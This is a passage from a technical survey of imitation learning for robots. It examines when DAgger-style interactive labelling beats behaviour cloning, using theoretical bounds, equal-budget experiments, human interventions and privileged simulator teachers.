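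The last policy can be the worst, even though it has trained on the most data. Cheng and Boots show this with a simple two-step task in which a policy is a single number x, which it outputs at both steps. The state starts at 0 and moves to 10x after the first step. At the second step, the expert's action equals the state, and the cost is the squared difference between the policy's output and the state. The policy x = 0 has zero cost. Suppose a rounding error makes the first policy x = 1. It reaches state 10, where the expert's label is 10, so the second policy is x = 10, which reaches state 100. The third policy is x = 55, the average of the labels 10 and 100, and the fourth is x = 220. The cost, 81x², rises from 81 for the first policy to about 3.9 million for the fourth.

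The theorem requires losses to have an upper limit, and the losses in this example have none. Cheng and Boots point out that performance can still get worse from round to round when there is a limit. The guarantee is weak here because ε_N is large, even though the set of policies contains a perfect one. ε_N covers the states visited by all the policies combined, and no single number fits the labels 10, 100 and 550.

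Whether the sequence of policies converges depends on a ratio θ, which is how strongly a change in the policy shifts the states it visits, divided by how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. In the example, θ is 10. Cheng and Boots prove that the policies converge whenever θ is below 1, and that the last policy's excess loss then shrinks at least as fast as N^(2θ−2). For θ = 0.5, this rate is 1/N. For θ = 0.9, cutting the excess loss by a factor of ten could take 100,000 times as many rounds.

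*Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) restates the result in terms of *dynamic regret*, which compares each policy with the best one for that round's states instead of with a single policy for all rounds. DAgger's average dynamic regret goes to zero if the same ratio is below 1. In general, this is much harder to achieve. *Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that it is equivalent to finding a fixed point, which here means a policy that would not change if retrained on the states it visits. The paper also shows that a method that could efficiently find such a point for every problem of this type would solve a class of problems that had no known fast algorithm at the time.

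When θ is above 1, keeping some weight on the expert's own demonstrations in every round of training can stabilise the sequence of policies. For θ = 1.5, Cheng and Boots's condition requires that weight to be more than half the weight on the new data. Sharing control with the expert can also stabilise the sequence, but for a 100-step task with the same θ, the expert would have to make about 99% of the decisions to meet their condition, leaving very few of the learner's own states to label. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) instead penalises each new policy for moving far from the previous one in the states that the previous one visited.

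### Other starting points and other roads

The state distribution d_π depends on the policy, on where the runs start, and on how the surroundings respond to each action. DAgger changes only the policy from round to round, and under its theorem the other two stay fixed. A loss of 0.001 on a car's own states therefore covers only the states it visits on the training roads, in the same weather and with the same tyres.

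Suppose wet roads make up 0.1% of the steps in training and 30% of the steps in winter. A policy that steers wrongly on every wet step and correctly on every dry one has a loss of 0.001 in training. In winter its loss is 0.3, before counting any further errors the bad steering causes. If training included no wet roads, the training loss would put no limit on the winter loss. The recoverability u can also change, because even the expert needs longer to straighten a car on ice.

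The bound also includes the expert's own failures, through the term J(π*). A drone that copied its pilot perfectly would hit branches as often as he did. Within the training environment, ε_N averages over both self-induced and externally caused states, though further rounds target only the self-induced ones.

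## When do labels on the robot's own states beat more demonstrations?

In Super Tux Kart, extra expert laps did not improve the kart's driving, while labels on the kart's own states stopped it from falling off the track. Other robots learn well from demonstrations alone, which are usually easier to collect because the expert just does the task. Which kind of data is more worth collecting depends a good deal on whether the policy could copy the expert exactly and whether the expert ever visits the states where the policy goes wrong.

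### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from limits on what the policy can represent or sense.

In the *easy* regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. With enough demonstrations, its error on the expert's states falls to zero. A robot that makes no errors on those states never leaves them, so behaviour cloning is enough.

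In the other two regimes, no available policy matches the expert exactly, so some error ε remains however many demonstrations there are. For example, a drone's camera may miss a trunk that its pilot can see. The outcome then depends on whether the demonstrations include the states that the errors lead to. Spencer and colleagues measure this with the *density ratio* d_π(s)/d_π*(s), how many times as often the learner visits state s as the expert does. In the middle regime, which they call "Goldilocks", this ratio stays below some finite number C for every state. In the *hard* regime, the learner reaches states that the expert never visits, so the ratio is infinite.

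A finite C limits the damage that errors can do. The learner's average loss on its own states equals its average loss on the expert's states once each state is weighted by the ratio, so

E[ℓ(s, π)] with s drawn from d_π ≤ C · E[ℓ(s, π)] with s drawn from d_π* ≤ Cε.

Each disagreement adds at most u to the cost, and there are T steps, so the extra cost of a run is at most TCuε. The older bound of T²ε also holds, so the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most the smaller of the two.

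In the invented lane-keeping example, the first learned policy spent 90 of its 1,000 steps more than half a metre off centre. The expert spent none there, so the ratio of the learner's time there to the expert's is infinite. If the expert had spent one step in 1,000 there, C would be at least 90. With u = 10, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the new bound would then allow at least 90 bad steps per drive, which is useless because T²ε already limits them to 10. If the expert weaved about enough to bring C down to 2, the bound would be 2 bad steps, close to the 1 that DAgger's own bound gives for the same error rate. So the expert's straying does not help much unless it takes the expert to the learner's states fairly often.

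Only the hard regime needs an expert to label the learner's states. For the middle regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of methods that needs only recorded demonstrations and a simulator. ALICE runs the learner in the simulator to see where it goes, then gives more weight in training to the recorded states that the learner visits most. This helps a policy with limited capacity fit the states it will meet. It also removes the factor C from the bound, which becomes Tu(ε + γ), where γ is the error in estimating the ratios. Reweighting doesn't work in the hard regime because it can't supply labels for states missing from the recordings.

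Spencer and colleagues suspect that the middle regime is common in practice, but they could not test this in their experiments because the standard benchmarks were too easy. Behaviour cloning with 25 demonstrations left ALICE almost nothing to improve. It scored 4,605 on a simulated running robot, where the expert scored 4,487, and 5,349 on a walking one, where the expert scored 5,496.

### The case against interaction

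Foster and colleagues make a stronger argument for plain demonstrations, and theirs allows for limited data. They study behaviour cloning with the *log loss*, which charges the policy log(1/p) whenever it gave probability p to the action the expert took. Much of modern machine learning, including language models, already trains this way. If the policy class contains B policies, one of which is the expert's, and the expert always acts the same way in the same state, then n demonstrations guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ that the extra cost per run is at most

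8R log(2B/δ)/n,

where R is the most that a whole run can cost. The horizon appears only through R. If every step can cost up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, not its square. DAgger's bound does no better than this unless u is well below 1.

The proof gets around the shift in states by comparing runs in which the expert and the clone have the same start and meet the same chance events. These runs are identical until the first disagreement, so the probability that a run contains at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving, and it can be measured on the expert's runs. The clone does as well as the expert on a run without any disagreement, and worse by at most R on a run with one. The older analysis estimated this probability by multiplying the average error per step by T, which introduced the second factor of T. Foster and colleagues show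 that training with the log loss controls the probability for the whole run directly.

They also prove that no method can guarantee a much better result. In some tasks with two states, two actions and u = 1, every method, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times T/n.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the policy class does not contain the expert, and even its best policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's steps, the standard bound for cloning gains a term of RTε, which is the quadratic penalty again. The policy must also use the same rule, or at least shared parameters, at every step, as nearly all neural-network policies do. With a separate rule for each step, log B grows with T, and DAgger can be better. If the expert sometimes acts at random, about T² demonstrations can be necessary, and interaction doesn't remove that requirement. Finally,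 n is the number of whole runs, so a DAgger run in which the expert labels all 100 steps counts the same as one demonstration.

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on tasks including a simulated walker and an Atari game. On those two, the clone's loss did not grow with the length of the run once they scaled the rewards to keep R fixed. In both, the expert was a neural network with the same architecture as the clone, so the policy class was certain to contain the expert's policy, which is not guaranteed when the expert is a human driver.

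Even when the learner's policy class contains the expert, interaction can help for a reason unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a wrong first action is simple to correct in the second step. A clone has to learn the complicated pattern, because the demonstrations contain no wrong first actions. DAgger can take wrong first actions and learn the simple correction in the states that follow, so the number of runs it needs does not depend on how complicated the pattern is.

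### Continuous actions and spread-out data

Exact agreement with the expert is a reasonable goal when the actions are button presses, but not when they are steering angles. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with learning a smooth curve from n exact samples. The typical error at a new point shrinks like 1/n, yet the learner gets essentially no new point exactly right. The learner then disagrees with the expert at almost every step of every run, so the guarantee of Foster and colleagues gives no useful bound.

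Simchowitz and colleagues prove exponential error growth with a pair of machines, each with its own expert. Both machines damp out disturbances if left alone. The demonstrations that matter lie along a line where the two machines and their experts look identical. Off the line, the machines need different corrections, so any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert along the line must amplify deviations from the line on at least one machine. By the theorem, the error grows by at least 5% per step, or a factor of about 130 over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. When the team trained ordinary clones on this system, the error on held-out demonstrations kept falling while the error in use rose.

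The robot can't learn which machine it has from more demonstrations along the line. It could learn this from a label slightly off the line, where the two experts act differently and where a drifting robot ends up. The problem is worse if the machine itself amplifies disturbances. For some such systems, the error can double at every step for any learner that sees only expert data, whatever form its policy takes.

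Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works again if the expert's states are spread out enough. Roughly, the states must fill a region around the usual path, and their density must change gradually and leave little probability near the region's edge. The expert must also recover from disturbances, and the expert's and learner's policies must both be smooth. The error in use then exceeds the training error by a factor proportional to the horizon, plus a small term for states near or beyond the edge. Spreading out the expert's states has much the same effect as a finite C in the middle regime, because the expert has already been near the states where the learner will go wrong.

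### The price of a label

Li and Zhang accept the result of Foster and colleagues but count individual labels instead of whole runs. With T = R = 100, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the cloning bound requires about 14,000 demonstrations, or 1.4 million labelled steps, to guarantee no more than one extra bad step per drive. STAGGER, the version of DAgger that labels one state per run, needs about 20,000 labels for the same guarantee if u = 10. This saves the expert time, but the car still has to make 20,000 drives.

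Both numbers are upper limits, so the factor of 70 between them is only a rough guide. Without the constants and logarithms, the ratio is R/u, which is 10 here. Li and Zhang conclude that interaction is more cost-effective when the cost of an interactive label is much less than R/u times that of a demonstrated one. A drone pilot who has to label slowed-down video may well cost several times as much per label as one who just flies, which could eliminate the advantage. If one mistake ruins the whole run, u equals R, and interaction has no advantage by this measure.

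On several of the four simulated control tasks tested, each with runs of 1,000 steps, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels. The reduction in labels was smaller on the easier tasks.

Li and Zhang's WARM-STAGGER also combines demonstrations with labels on the robot's own states. It first discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations, then uses the expert's labels to choose among the rest. They prove that the result is never much worse than using either source alone, and they construct a task where the combination needs far less labelling than either. DAgger as people usually run it is already a hybrid of this kind, since its first round collects demonstrations.

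Viano and colleagues give another reason to query the expert during training. Their algorithm, OVI, only has to represent the expert's value function, and they prove that learning from recordings alone can't in general succeed under such a weak requirement. A learner that matches the expert's results with different actions also visits different states. If the expert always passed trees on the left and the learner passes them on the right because that is just as good, the recordings don't show what to do next. Some methods of this type fail even with unlimited recordings. This supports asking the expert about the learner's own states, but it doesn't favor DAgger in particular, because DAgger still tries to copy the expert's actions.

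### Experiments with equal budgets

DAgger changes where the data comes from and also adds more of it, so a fair comparison has to hold the amount fixed. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a simulated arm that pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target. Eleven objects share a square less than half a metre wide. The expert is a program that always sees every object. The learner loses sight of some whenever the arm blocks the camera, so it can't always copy the expert exactly, which puts the problem outside the easy regime.

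A learner trained with 26,373 labels on the expert's states succeeded in 66.7% of 511 test scenes. With the same network, amount of training and number of labels, but with the labels on states that a learner had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. Increasing the expert-state labels to 111,555 raised success only to 78.8%, so using about four times as many demonstrations helped less than labeling learner states instead of expert states. Three full rounds of DAgger, with the same 111,555 labels in total, reached 90.7%.

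More demonstrations helped here by 12 points, though they never helped with the kart. The object positions differed from scene to scene, so extra demonstrations included new arrangements.

Park and colleagues' humanoid experiment matched the number of recorded runs across the two groups. Each round added 200 successful recoveries from the learner's failed runs, while the control group got 600 extra demonstrations from ordinary starting positions. The learners' success rates come from 100 test runs per task.

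| Training data | Recorded runs | Picking | Drawer | Button | Walking and picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 200 | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| Plus 1 round of recoveries | 400 | 17% | 55% | 58% | 1% |
| Plus 2 rounds | 600 | 30% | 54% | 62% | 7% |
| Plus 3 rounds | 800 | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |
| Demonstrations only | 800 | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
| The expert itself | – | 88.6% | 74% | 81% | 76% |

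Recoveries clearly helped on the two picking tasks, raising success to 54% and 18%, while extra demonstrations left both at zero. For the drawer, the difference between 60% and 54% could easily be chance with 100 runs each, and the 12-point difference for the button is not quite conclusive. Grasping probably gains most because a hand that arrives slightly out of position needs a correction that clean demonstrations don't contain, while a robot can pull a drawer or touch a button from a less exact position. The recoveries began partway through a run, so the DAgger dataset probably had fewer labels than the control.

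Both experiments are consistent with the result from Foster and colleagues, which assumes that the policy class contains the expert. That assumption fails in both experiments because the expert used information that the learner could not see.

### Pushing the expert off course

Demonstrations can also cover states like the learner's without the learner ever driving. DART (Laskey et al., 2017) adds noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration. If the noise pushes the car towards the verge, the driver steers back, and the recording contains a recovery. The amount of noise matters, because too little adds nothing and too much fills the data with states that the learner will never reach.

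DART therefore takes the noise from the learner's own mistakes. It compares the learner's actions with the expert's on the recorded states and computes the covariance Σ̂ of the differences, which describes how large the errors are in each direction and how they go together. As Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, set out the method, the noise for the next demonstrations has covariance

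αΣ̂/(T · tr Σ̂),

where tr Σ̂ is the total variance and α is a guess at the squared error that the finished policy will build up over a run. The learner's errors thus fix the shape of the noise and α fixes its size. The expert still has to control a machine that keeps jerking about, and a bad guess for α means doing the demonstrations again.

Wang and Kantor add the noise in software, by shifting the recorded joint positions of a robot arm. They then compute a smooth path from each shifted position back to the recorded motion and use that path as the label. Pomerleau did much the same with ALVINN's camera images, but he chose the size of the shifts himself. Wang and Kantor estimate it by running the policy in a simulator while pulling its actions part of the way towards the expert's. They repeat this at 13 strengths of pull and extrapolate to the policy acting alone.

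The experiments added calibrated noise to a version of DAgger in which the expert, here an automatic path planner, takes over when the robot is in trouble. In a two-dimensional simulation with a three-jointed arm, behaviour cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. Five rounds of expert takeovers raised this to 87.3%, and the same takeovers with calibrated noise raised it to 89.3%. Averaged over the rounds, the noise added 2.8 percentage points. The best amount of noise fell as the policy improved, from 8–16 times the size of a typical movement step in round 1 to 2–4 times by round 4. Noise of 16 times the step size helped in the first round but did harm by the fifth.

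In a more realistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, success was about 58% after two rounds of takeovers, the same as with cloning. Most failures were collisions in the first second, so the planner had little chance to demonstrate a correction. With noise, success was 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, though each figure is uncertain by four or five points either way because there were only three repetitions. Every noisy policy also learned from the takeovers, so these results show that noise can help when combined with interaction but don't establish that it can replace interaction.

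Noise of this kind works best for small errors in the robot's own position, where the correction can be computed from geometry. It covers only states close to the motions the expert has already made. Even for the lever task, Wang and Kantor had to pair the shifted joint positions with the original camera images, which no longer quite matched. Shifting the recorded joint positions also can't create a state in which the arm has knocked over a cup. DART can, because it nudges the real robot, but only if a nudge happens to cause the same accident that the learner would.

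### Which errors the loop repairs

The failures in the object-retrieval task suggest that DAgger helps most when the robot can still recover from a state it has brought about itself. The cloned policy ran out of time or movement in 18.0% of scenes and pushed an object out of the workspace in another 15.3%. After three rounds of DAgger, these figures fell to 2.1% and 7.2%. The expert itself lost an object in 3.3% of scenes. After a useless push, the arm can still make a better one, and the expert's label shows which. Once an object has left the workspace, the run is over, so the policy has to learn to avoid the error instead of correcting it.

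Labels also help only if the policy can recognise the state. When Boyalakuntla and colleagues removed the network's memory of earlier observations, success fell by 4.9 points, more than the combined gain from the second and third rounds of DAgger. Without memory, the policy has no record of where an object was before the arm hid it, and scenes that need different pushes can look the same.

DAgger-style collection works well for states that the robot's own actions lead to when the current policy reaches them often, the expert can still finish the task from there, and the policy's inputs distinguish them from states that need a different action. A slightly off grasp meets all three conditions. An error that occurs once in 100,000 steps does not meet the first, because a round of about 30,000 labels will probably miss it.

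The three rounds of object retrieval added 20.4, 2.0 and 1.7 points. The later gains may be smaller partly because the robot had almost no new states left to find, since the first round labels the errors that the clone makes most often and the next policy makes fewer of them. But the 95% intervals for the last two gains extend from just below zero to 4.0 and 3.5 points, so these rounds may have done nothing or about twice as much as the averages suggest. The learner also had less room to improve. The first round closed 68% of the gap to the expert's own 96.7%, and each of the next two closed about a fifth of what remained. The amount of training also stayed the same while the dataset grew, so by round 3 the network saw each label about half as often as in round 1.

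Gains do not always shrink from round to round, either. The humanoid's picking improved by 17, 13 and then 24 points over three rounds, so a team that stopped after the second because progress had slowed would have missed the largest gain.

Even a completely flat curve would apply only to the test scenes. In object retrieval, those were new arrangements from the same simulator, with the same number of objects, all in shapes the robot knew in advance. The curve would have flattened in the same way even if the policy could not handle unfamiliar shapes.

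## Which states can human correction not supply, and can simulation fill the gap?

The experts in the object-retrieval and humanoid experiments were programs, which could label every state the robot reached. For folding a jacket or driving in traffic, the expert is usually a person. People label slowly and, like the drone pilot with his disconnected joystick, often inaccurately. Many teams therefore use a form of DAgger in which a person corrects the robot in only some of the states it reaches.

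### Why people take over instead of labelling everything

In its original form, DAgger needs an expert action at every step, even while the policy is driving. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains that letting some of the driver's commands through does not solve the problem of missing feedback, because a wheel that works only some of the time feels as if it responds late. People tend to react to the delay by turning too hard. Pilots who overcorrect this way can set an aircraft swinging from side to side.

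In human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, the person decides who has control. The procedure is:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run the robot while the expert watches.
3. When the expert thinks the robot has entered an unsafe state, the expert takes over completely. This is an *intervention*.
4. The expert brings the robot back to a safe state, and a computer records each observation together with the expert's action.
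5. The expert hands control back, and the policy carries on.
6. After several runs, add the recordings to the data, retrain, and start again from step 2.

Only step 4 produces new data. The expert has full control during that step, so the labels should be as good as those in a demonstration.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Behavior cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the driver's commands reached the car less often, falling to about 44% of the time by round 5. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay made the labels worse, though they did not measure label quality.

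Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car among simulated obstacles. Over about a kilometre, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle over a similar distance, and HG-DAgger's did neither. A difference of one event of each kind is very weak evidence about which of the two DAgger methods is better, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for more testing.

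### What the recordings leave out

In its bad drives, the invented lane-keeping car took 20 steps to drift from 0.2 to 0.5 metres off centre and another 30 to reach the lane marking. Suppose the driver takes over at 0.5 metres. The 20 steps before that produce no labels, because the policy was in control. The driver's actions are recorded as the car passes back through the same offsets, but by then it is pointing towards the centre. A car 0.3 metres out and still heading outward needs different steering, and the data has no example of it. The retrained policy therefore has no example of how to stop the drift before 0.5 metres.

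Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, recover some of this information from the timing of the takeover. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that the robot was doing well enough whenever the expert left it alone and was in a bad state when the expert stepped in. The learner combines these judgements with the recorded corrections to estimate how good each action is in each state. In a driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control (a few hundred samples). But a takeover shows only that the drift was bad, not which steering angle would have stopped it. The lack of a takeover is also ambiguous, since the expert may have been satisfied or may not have noticed the problem. Spencer and colleagues accept that a policy which is optimal everywhere would need the expert's answer everywhere, and they aim instead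 for one good enough that nobody has to step in.

The data also lacks the states that would have followed if the supervisor had not taken over. A kitchen robot whose supervisor always catches the cup in time has no data on what to do with a cup on the floor. Once the robot works without a supervisor, it can reach these states. DAgger is meant to find such self-induced states, but the supervisor who makes the data collection safe also keeps the robot from reaching them.

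Some states are too dangerous to approach even under supervision. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react to it quickly. A drone flying at 7 metres per second covers 3.5 metres in half a second, more than the typical distance between trees in the dense forest from the earlier DAgger experiment. Experts also avoid risky places when they can, so the data is likely to be thinnest where a mistake would do the most harm.

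Sometimes the expert does not know the right action, as when the drone pilot could barely see the branches. If a person doesn't recognise that a state is dangerous, they won't take over or provide a label.

These gaps also make it harder to apply DAgger's guarantee, which depends on the policy's average error over all the states it visits. HG-DAgger records only the states reached while a person is steering, so the person chooses when recording starts and partly determines which states follow. A low error on those states doesn't by itself limit the error on the others the policy visits.

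### Taking over earlier

A supervisor who steps in early prevents more damage and labels states closer to the start of the error, while one who waits lets the robot get into more trouble and then records how to get out of it. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a robot arm in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026). For early takeovers, the operator wore a headset that overlaid the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds on the real scene, and stepped in if the path looked wrong. For late takeovers, the operator watched without a headset and stepped in when an error happened or seemed likely.

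The table gives success rates for policies that learned by copying the corrections, as in HG-DAgger. Each policy trained on the original demonstrations plus five corrected runs, and each figure comes from 25 test runs.

| Task | Late takeovers | Early takeovers | Three late runs and two early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 56% | 60% |
| Folding a towel | 48% | 40% | 52% |
| Putting a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 36% |
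| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Average | 37% | 40% | 52% |

Early takeovers alone gave no consistent advantage, but mixing the two kinds of correction did best on all four tasks, which fits the idea that they cover different states. The evidence isn't strong, because one test run changes a figure by 4 points and each policy learned from only five corrected runs. Most of the average gain comes from the lemon task.

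Policies trained on late corrections also often performed unnecessary recoveries, roughly ten times as often as policies trained on early corrections. When much of the data shows a robot getting out of trouble, the policy may copy those movements when there is no trouble. Adding recovery states can therefore make ordinary behaviour worse if the policy cannot tell when it needs to recover.

Jiang and colleagues also propose a different training method, PHIL. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps producing plans that the robot does not carry out. PHIL pairs each of these plans with what the operator did from the same state, and trains the policy to prefer the operator's version. The policy thus learns something about mistakes the robot never made, but the training data still lacks the states those mistakes would have led to.

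With this training, early takeovers averaged 54% across the four tasks and late ones 31%. The mixture that had worked best for HG-DAgger reached only 12%. So the best time to take over depends on how the policy learns from the correction, and the result for mixed data may not hold for other methods. Jiang and colleagues' main comparison, 70.3% for PHIL against 44.0% for HG-DAgger, changes both the timing and the training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

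### Corrections on recent robots

*Pixel-UMI* tests which parts of a corrected run to keep, using a robot that folds boxes and hangs jackets. In each of two rounds, the team collected 60 successful corrected runs per task. One policy trained on the whole runs, including the stretches when the robot acted alone, and another trained only on the stretches when the operator had control. Both also trained on the original human demonstrations. Progress through the task, averaged over the two tasks with 20 trials per experiment, was as follows.

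| Robot data added | Before corrections | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected runs | 6.8% | 50.7% | 79.8% |
| Operator's stretches only | 6.8% | 47.3% | 69.8% |

The whole runs did better even though they include the mistakes that led to the takeovers, recorded as correct actions. One likely reason is that the original demonstrations came from people using handheld grippers, so they show how the hands moved but not what commands a robot needs to push a cardboard tab into a slot. The stretches the robot completed alone supplied such commands for the parts of the task it already did well. A policy trained on the corrected robot runs without the human demonstrations reached 73.4%, but the team could collect those runs only because the human demonstrations had given them a policy worth correcting.

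Only successful runs entered the data. If a jacket became so tangled that neither the policy nor the operator could fix it, the robot learned nothing from that state. DreamVLA's filter for successful recoveries has the same effect.

A person can correct a robot without taking the controls. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets a user draw a path on the camera image, mark a target point or give a rough direction. A small model turns this into a draft movement, which the robot's own policy then refines. One of the policies tested was π0.5, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. After two or three rounds of DAgger, π0.5's average success over three tasks had risen by 15.5%, and the average number of corrections had fallen from 2.86 to 1.60. On a task of putting bread into a toaster, average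 success across three policies rose by 21.3%, and average corrections fell from 2.60 to 0.47.

In another task, the robot pushed a ball across an uneven platform. Its demonstrations covered five layouts, and the test used a sixth. Users steered the robot through the new layout, and their runs became training data. Human correction can therefore also supply externally caused states, such as a new layout, but only those that occur while someone is there to correct the robot.

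Zou and colleagues also filtered their data, keeping successful runs that resembled the expert demonstrations and did not take too long. With 20 runs in each training set, the filtered data gave better results than a random selection on all three tasks, partly because the unfiltered runs made the robot's movements jerky. Filtering may reduce coverage, though, since it would tend to remove long, awkward recoveries from rare states.

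In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used HG-DAgger to train a two-armed robot to fold shirts, skirts, trousers and towels with a single policy. Each trial began with a garment dropped at random into a basket. In 20 trials per garment, the robot succeeded on 95% of shirts, 100% of skirts, 75% of trousers and 100% of towels, an average of 92.5%. An existing VLA called π0, fine-tuned for the same tasks, averaged 76.3%. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the corrections, because the models also differed in design and pretraining. With the same folding data, increasing pretraining on other robot recordings from 500 to 5,000 hours raised success on shirts from 55% to 100%.

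### What a falling intervention rate measures

As a policy improves, people step in less often. Su and colleagues suggest using the intervention rate as a practical sign of whether the robot needs more corrections. The rate is easy to measure and, unlike a test on recorded demonstrations, reflects how the policy performs in the states it reaches itself.

But the rate also depends on the person. Zou and colleagues compared new and experienced users on the bread task with the same policy and set-up. The new users, six volunteers with five minutes of instruction, got about as far through the task as the experienced ones but needed more corrections. The experienced users knew the policy well enough to prevent failures instead of repairing them. So if the same operators work through several rounds of DAgger, the number of corrections could fall partly because the operators get better at correcting.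 It could also fall because they trust the robot more or pay less attention.

Counting interventions does not show how bad the prevented failures would have been. A robot that needs help once a day to avoid dropping a towel has the same intervention rate as one that needs it to avoid dropping a kettle. A low count in a small test also does not rule out fairly common failures. A policy that needs help in one run out of 20 will get through 20 runs without any help 36% of the time.

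With HG-DAgger, a falling rate also reduces the supply of data. In Kelly and colleagues' last round, the policy avoided trouble so well that they could not collect the planned 2,000 labels. Take a lane-keeping car that needs one two-second takeover in 100 four-second drives. Those drives contain 10,000 decisions, but HG-DAgger records only 50 of them. Full relabelling would record all 10,000, although most would be near the centre of the lane and would add little. The rarer the remaining errors are, the more hours a supervisor has to watch for each new correction. (Some robots decide for themselves when to ask for help, which saves the watching but relies on the robot to notice the problem.)

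### A teacher inside the simulator

In a simulator, nobody has to prevent crashes, and the expert can be a program that is given the exact position of every object. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a driving policy this way in the CARLA simulator. They call the expert a privileged agent because it receives information that the finished car will not have. The expert is more commonly called the *teacher*, and the policy that learns from it is called the *student*.

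The teacher sees a map of the surrounding 64 × 64 metres showing lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. It learned to drive from about four hours of recordings of CARLA's built-in autopilot. During training, the team shifted these maps by up to a metre and rotated them by up to 5 degrees to teach it to return to its lane. Pomerleau did the same with camera images, but shifting a map gives an exact view from the new position.

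The student receives only a forward-facing camera image, its speed and an instruction such as "turn left". It first learned to copy the teacher on the recorded drives. Then it drove by itself, and for every state it reached, the simulator gave the teacher the matching map and the teacher supplied the correct path. This is DAgger with full relabelling. The teacher doesn't get tired or need to feel the car respond, and it can label states where the car is already on the pavement.

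It can also give several labels for one state. At a junction, the teacher gave the student the correct path for turning left, turning right, going straight and following the lane, whichever the car was doing. A human driver demonstrates only one of these at a time.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of each part on routes through a town and in weather that the student had not seen.

| How the student learned from the teacher | Routes completed |
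|---|---|
| Recorded drives, one instruction per state | 16% |
| Student's own drives, one instruction per state | 64% |
| Recorded drives, all four instructions per state | 96% |
| Student's own drives, all four instructions per state | 100% |

Labeling the student's own states quadrupled the success rate when each state had one label, but added only 4 percentage points when each had four. The extra labels probably already taught the student some of the same recoveries. For example, a label for turning right when the car is halfway through a left turn shows the student how to get out of a position that is wrong for its instruction. The recorded drives also lacked the artificial disturbances that earlier driving systems relied on, so plain copying may be able to do better than 16%.

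Bagnell describes the general method in lecture slides also titled *Learning by Cheating*. The designer builds a simulator and finds a teacher policy, using whatever hidden information makes the task easier. A student then trains on the states it reaches itself, with the sensor data it will have in the real world, while the teacher corrects it. Robots have learned to walk, grasp and navigate this way.

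### When the teacher sees too much

The teacher's extra information can also make its labels impossible for the student to imitate. A student whose camera shows only a van can't learn when to swerve around a pedestrian hidden behind it, just as the drone couldn't learn to avoid a trunk outside its frame.

Sometimes the learner can work out the hidden fact from what has happened so far. Bagnell describes a game with five doors, one of which gives a reward every time. The expert knows which door it is and always picks it, so each demonstration repeats a single choice. A cloned policy learns to repeat its last choice. In one run it picked a wrong door first and stayed with it for all 100 turns. With DAgger, the learner makes wrong choices during training and the expert labels them with the right door. The learner can't know the right door in advance, but its history shows which doors have failed.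 In one run it tried four wrong doors, found the right one on the fifth turn and stayed there.

Cloning also found the right door in a run where the expert occasionally made mistakes during the demonstrations. Those demonstrations would have included some switches from a wrong door to the right one, much as recordings of a weaving driver include some recoveries.

Interaction works in such cases if the expert can recover from any mistake with limited loss of performance and the student, after seeing enough, can do as well as the expert. The method fails if the student has to take an action only to get information. An expert that knows which cupboard contains the cup never opens a door to look, so its labels never include searching.

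*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem of this kind in a Unitree G1, a two-legged robot trained in simulation to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. Its teacher was a scripted controller that was given the bowl's exact position and followed fixed phases: walk, reach, descend, close the gripper, lift. The student received images from two cameras and readings from its joints, but not the current phase or any earlier images. Near the switch from walking to reaching, almost the same view could come with a command to walk or a command to reach.

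The team generated 150,000 demonstrations, each in a different simulated scene, in about 40 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. This gave them the equivalent of 650 hours of robot experience. The cloned policy's success rate in simulation rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, but was still 67% with 150,000. The policy tended to reach for the bowl as soon as it got near, and missed because it was still too far away.

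Rayyan and colleagues decided against DAgger because labels on the student's own states would still depend on the hidden phase, though they did not test this. They also think a short memory of past images would probably reveal some of the phase, in which case DAgger might have worked better than they expected.

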